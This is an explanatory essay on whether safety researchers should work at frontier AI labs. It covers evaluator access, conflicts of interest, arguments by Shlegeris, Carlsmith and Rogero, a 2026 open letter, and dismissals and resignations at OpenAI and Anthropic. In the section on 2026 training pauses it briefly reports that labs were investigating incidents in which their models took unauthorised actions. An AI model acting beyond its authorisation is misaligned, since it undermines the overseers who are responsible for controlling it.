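Labs have begun to let evaluators work inside them but keep some control over what the evaluators publish. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations the next month. The four organisations choose their own conclusions but work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential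 information and ask them to delay publication. An applicant reading one of these reports should check what the evaluator was allowed to examine and whether the company cut anything.

People who work at a lab know things that no report will contain. But those who distrust its leaders are more likely to have left, or never to have joined, and those who remain usually own shares in the lab. Former employees have the opposite bias, and some now work for competitors. Advisers outside the labs can also have ties to them, as 80,000 Hours does to Anthropic. An adviser can reduce such a conflict, as the METR employee did by selling all of their OpenAI shares. It helps to ask several people about events they witnessed, because bias is more likely to distort someone's general opinion of a leader than their account of a specific meeting.

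### Questions to ask before signing

An applicant has the most bargaining power between receiving an offer and accepting it. These questions are worth asking then, with the answers to the first two in writing:

- **Can I see the exit agreement and the equity documents now?** A lawyer should check whether the company can cancel vested shares, buy them back cheaply or exclude someone from a sale. At OpenAI, those powers were in incorporation papers that an employee might never have read.
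- **Will you ever ask me to sign something whose existence I can't disclose?**
- **Who would handle a complaint about the chief executive?** In 2024 Anthropic's anonymous line for breaches of its scaling policy sent reports to a cofounder, with the chief executive's sister as the alternative. An employee agreed that this could be awkward and offered to suggest adding another director.
- **How much computing power did this team request last quarter, and how much did it get?** A promised share of the total is less informative, as the superalignment team discovered.
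- **When did this team last delay or change a launch, and who made the final decision?**
- **Can you put me in touch with two people who left the team?** Ask them first whether they are free to criticise the company.

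## The case for joining a lab whose leaders one does not trust

Some safety researchers think that careless labs need concerned employees more than careful labs do. They are counting on inside influence, an employee's effect on a lab's safety through research, persuasion, dissent or the threat to leave.

### Ten people at a careless company

Buck Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made this argument in January 2025. He imagined a lab in a hurry, whose leaders sometimes mention the risks of AI but don't take seriously the danger that AI systems will pursue aims nobody intended (misalignment). Ten employees do take it seriously, but they have little political capital, so they can carry on only as long as tolerating them is easier than firing them. Their proposals have to use few resources and be easy for everyone else to comply with, or the company will reverse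 them. Shlegeris thought ten thoughtful people could still substantially reduce the risk from such a company. If he is right, k, the share of a job's benefit that doesn't depend on leaders, can be high even when the leaders are bad.

He expected the ten to have help from many more worried people outside the company, who could do research for them to apply. If the careless company were well ahead, he thought its more responsible rivals should perhaps concentrate on safety research it could use. If several companies were level, he thought the insiders should try to stop their own company from causing a disaster and leave research that would benefit everyone to people at other labs.

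Shlegeris sometimes pictured the group having 3% of the company's computing power. The person who had persuaded him to raise his estimate to that figure, apparently his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, explained in the comments that ten people among about 1,000 researchers would get 1% if the company divided its computing power by headcount. They might get more, because some of their requests would be obviously reasonable and easy to justify on other grounds. A critic whom other commenters call Rohin, apparently Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, also started from 1% but lowered his estimate to perhaps 0.3%. He argued that safety staff need less computing power than a capabilities team, and that the company would benefit less from their work.

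OpenAI's record suggests that 3% is too high an estimate. The superalignment team reportedly got 1% to 2% of the company's compute, even though a cofounder led it and OpenAI had publicly promised it compute. But Rohin didn't think the number mattered much, since people can do useful safety work with 0.3%.

Rohin's main objection was that "approximately zero useful things" leave everyone else's work undisturbed. He said production systems are complicated, and even finding out how they work means bothering colleagues. He later allowed one likely exception, checking the company's internal use of its models after the fact. Another commenter agreed, saying that staff at a busy company move on as soon as something just about works, so anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. A defender of the post replied that Rohin was generalising from Google,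 whose systems are more complicated than most.

A commenter, Zac, thought Shlegeris had far overestimated the influence and resources the ten would have. Rohin agreed if the ten were safety researchers picked at random, but thought a well-chosen group might achieve something. The reply conceded that some of the ten would need hustle and political skill that are unusual among safety researchers. An applicant who is good at research but bad at office politics should therefore be wary of using this argument to justify taking a job. The company could also decide that people worried about misalignment are a nuisance and stop hiring them, or move its most important project to a small trusted circle.

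In the same discussion, Shlegeris said that he usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, although it depends on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where many people would already try to put reasonable safety measures in place, so one more adds much less, though it may still be a good place to do research that other labs can use. His argument is therefore a reason to join the labs one trusts least, where one more person could make a bigger difference but is also more likely to be ignored.

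### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, much of it writing about how AI could cause a catastrophe. In November 2025 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave. He thought the work suited his background, and he wanted to see up close the companies he had been writing about. He felt better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some of its competitors', so he wasn't joining a company he thoroughly distrusted. But part of his reasoning also applies to people considering a lab they do distrust.

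Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. In his view, it is unusually likely to do things that leading labs are well placed to do, such as setting an example for the industry, publishing evidence of danger and supporting the right regulation. He thinks this outweighs its contribution to the AI race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He is also wary of plans that depend on Anthropic accepting crippling commercial losses.

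Carlsmith also wrote that this question doesn't settle whether he should work at Anthropic. An employee normally strengthens whatever a company is already doing, which is a good reason to avoid a harmful one. But a particular job can counteract that harm. Carlsmith knows safety researchers at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to work there.

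He acknowledged the drawbacks of joining. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligent AI safely. He wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't let Anthropic or anyone else try with what people know now. He conceded that his own job might not help much, because most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, however good those instructions are. His joining also concentrated safety researchers further at one company, and outsiders might take it as an endorsement. He published his disagreements with Anthropic partly to prevent that interpretation.

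Before he started, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He can publish on anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he is speaking for himself. He said that being unable to write as much as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. He also planned to keep in touch with people who see AI differently, and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to quit or see his Anthropic shares lose value.

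One reader asked Carlsmith why he would take shares when his work might lead him to conclude that training or releasing a model was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. But he thought it was too much money to turn down casually, and he wanted some of it for his family, his own freedom, and donations. (A commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at around $550,000.) He decided to accept the shares for now and give them up later if that seemed right.

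An Anthropic employee in the discussion said that the value of their shares hardly affected them when they argued for measures that would cost the company money. They thought they were more biased by their friends, their secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being in the know. A critic replied that people don't notice everything that sways them. Both could be right, in which case turning down the shares would remove only one of the biases. It might also reduce the employee's influence inside the company, because, as another commenter pointed out, colleagues may listen more readily to someone who would lose money along with them. But 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may worry about hiring someone who still has a stake in a lab.

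80,000 Hours thinks that changing a lab's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there. The chance to do so can be a bonus for someone who expects to do good in other ways. An employee can help a company act more ethically, especially a small company, but 80,000 Hours expects that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations will often change nothing and could backfire.

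### What employees changed in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. More than 1,300 people eventually signed.

The letter shows that many staff and some leaders publicly agreed, but not that the staff had changed the leaders' minds. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories also asked the government, not their employers, to act.

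Most employees didn't sign the open letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces an early count of 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of *Pacing the Frontier* signatories that day and found that 267 of the 1,134 were anonymous. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may have doubted that it was safe to sign by name, even with executives on the list.

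The letter's term "pacing" is a better example of inside influence. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, coined it. If so, Altman was using an employee's word when he told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to "pace" AI. This is influence over how leaders talk, which is easier to gain than influence over what they give up.

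The training pauses that summer came closer to a sacrifice. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to the growing concern that had produced the letter. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't need to slow down, so either it changed its mind or its steps were narrower than a general pause. But both companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions, and OpenAI had alarming test results, so they had reasons to pause even without the letter. The letter may have made a pause easier to defend, but a pause without an incident would have been much better evidence of inside influence. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

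OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, about a month later. Newspapers reported on 1 October that the company accused them of sharing confidential information. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It later called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

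Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when OpenAI asked it to examine the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said the company's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked. Korbak and colleagues denied leaking a story about Astra to a news site. They wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with outsiders.

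OpenAI hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether it fired the three researchers for a real breach, used a minor one as an excuse, or applied rules that nobody had explained. The researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. But in any of these cases, the dismissals could discourage other staff, because people who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. The dismissals also show the weakness in Shlegeris's plan. He wanted insiders to be less trouble to keep than to fire, but OpenAI fired these three even though they had important safety jobs.

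The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR. Yet OpenAI later agreed to let METR work inside the company. The researchers' letter may have helped, but Altman had already promised in September to give independent evaluators lasting access, so the company may already have planned to do this.

David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned around the same time, after three and a half years there, longer than most of his colleagues. Nobody has reported a link between his resignation and the dismissals. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he said he didn't stay to fight for change because he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider big changes, let alone make them. He concluded that much of the pressure for safety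 has to come from outside the company.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, and that it was improving its security, monitoring and work with outside evaluators. Some of that was under way before Robinson spoke out, so his resignation can't have caused all of it. His account does identify an obstacle that applicants may overlook, which is that a launch schedule can leave no time to develop a safety employee's ideas even when leaders haven't rejected them.

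### When the leaders share the worry

Jacob Coxon worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought staff at OpenAI hadn't fully absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as careful. If he is right, an applicant could join a lab whose leaders are honest and worried and still help build something dangerous.

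He was only one former employee, but Nolan reports that two senior people who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, wrote that the most senior employees at AI companies were the most concerned. He said the companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

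Hubinger and Marks had less reason than a departing employee to criticise Anthropic, which makes their agreement more convincing. It also counts in the company's favour that they felt able to say these things under their own names. But if the people with the most authority are already the most worried, a new employee won't achieve much by persuading them that AI is dangerous. They lack a way to slow down without handing the lead to someone else. Carlsmith had named Hubinger as someone whose work at Anthropic he thought worthwhile, and nothing Hubinger wrote contradicts that, because a person can do useful research at a company that has no adequate plan.

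Joe Rogero, who wrote the sceptical forum post about lab jobs, draws the opposite conclusion. When software engineers ask him whether to work at a frontier lab, he always says no. He thinks most of the safety work researchers do there enables or excuses building more powerful models without solving the hard problems, though he doesn't think labs will force safety researchers to do capabilities work. He judges a lab by whether it would notice that its safety efforts were failing and stop, and he thinks every major lab fails this test.

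He is just as doubtful about influencing a lab from the inside. An employee would have to reach a powerful position, avoid absorbing the company's outlook, push it to act against its financial interests, and survive the backlash for long enough to matter. Labs show their most sensitive information to senior people, and a whistleblower who speaks out once is unlikely to see it again. Whistleblowers may also wait too long for evidence that would convince the public.

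Rogero objects that labs use safety research to improve their products. Neel Nanda, who leads a team studying the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, has a good answer. He told 80,000 Hours that useful safety work will usually make a better product, because safety researchers and customers both want models to do what people intend. But he distinguishes work that mainly helps safety from work that mainly adds capabilities. Rogero's concern about time remains, because a better product can bring in money for the next, more dangerous model.

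One commenter argued that if labs had a 20% chance of making superintelligent AI safe, a person who raised it to 20.01% would have done something extraordinary. A critic replied that outside researchers might have an 80% chance, given enough time. If either group's success would be enough and their chances are independent, the new employee raises the overall chance by only 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002 percentage points, because outsiders would usually have solved the problem anyway. The employee does net harm if speeding up AI lowers the outsiders' chance by more than 0.0025 points. But if the outsiders' chance is only 10%, the employee adds 0.009 points and would have to lower the outsiders' chance by about 0.011 points to cancel the benefit. The case for joining is much stronger for someone who doubts that outsiders will succeed.

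The best reply to Rogero is that someone has to put the outsiders' research into practice. A lab with no alignment researchers may ignore a good solution or apply it badly. Rogero answered that a lab's capabilities staff could probably follow a flawless manual if outsiders wrote one. But nobody has such a manual, and until someone does, labs will need people who understand unfinished research well enough to adapt it to each new model. That is a good reason for every lab to have some of these people, but a weaker reason for another to join a lab that already has many.
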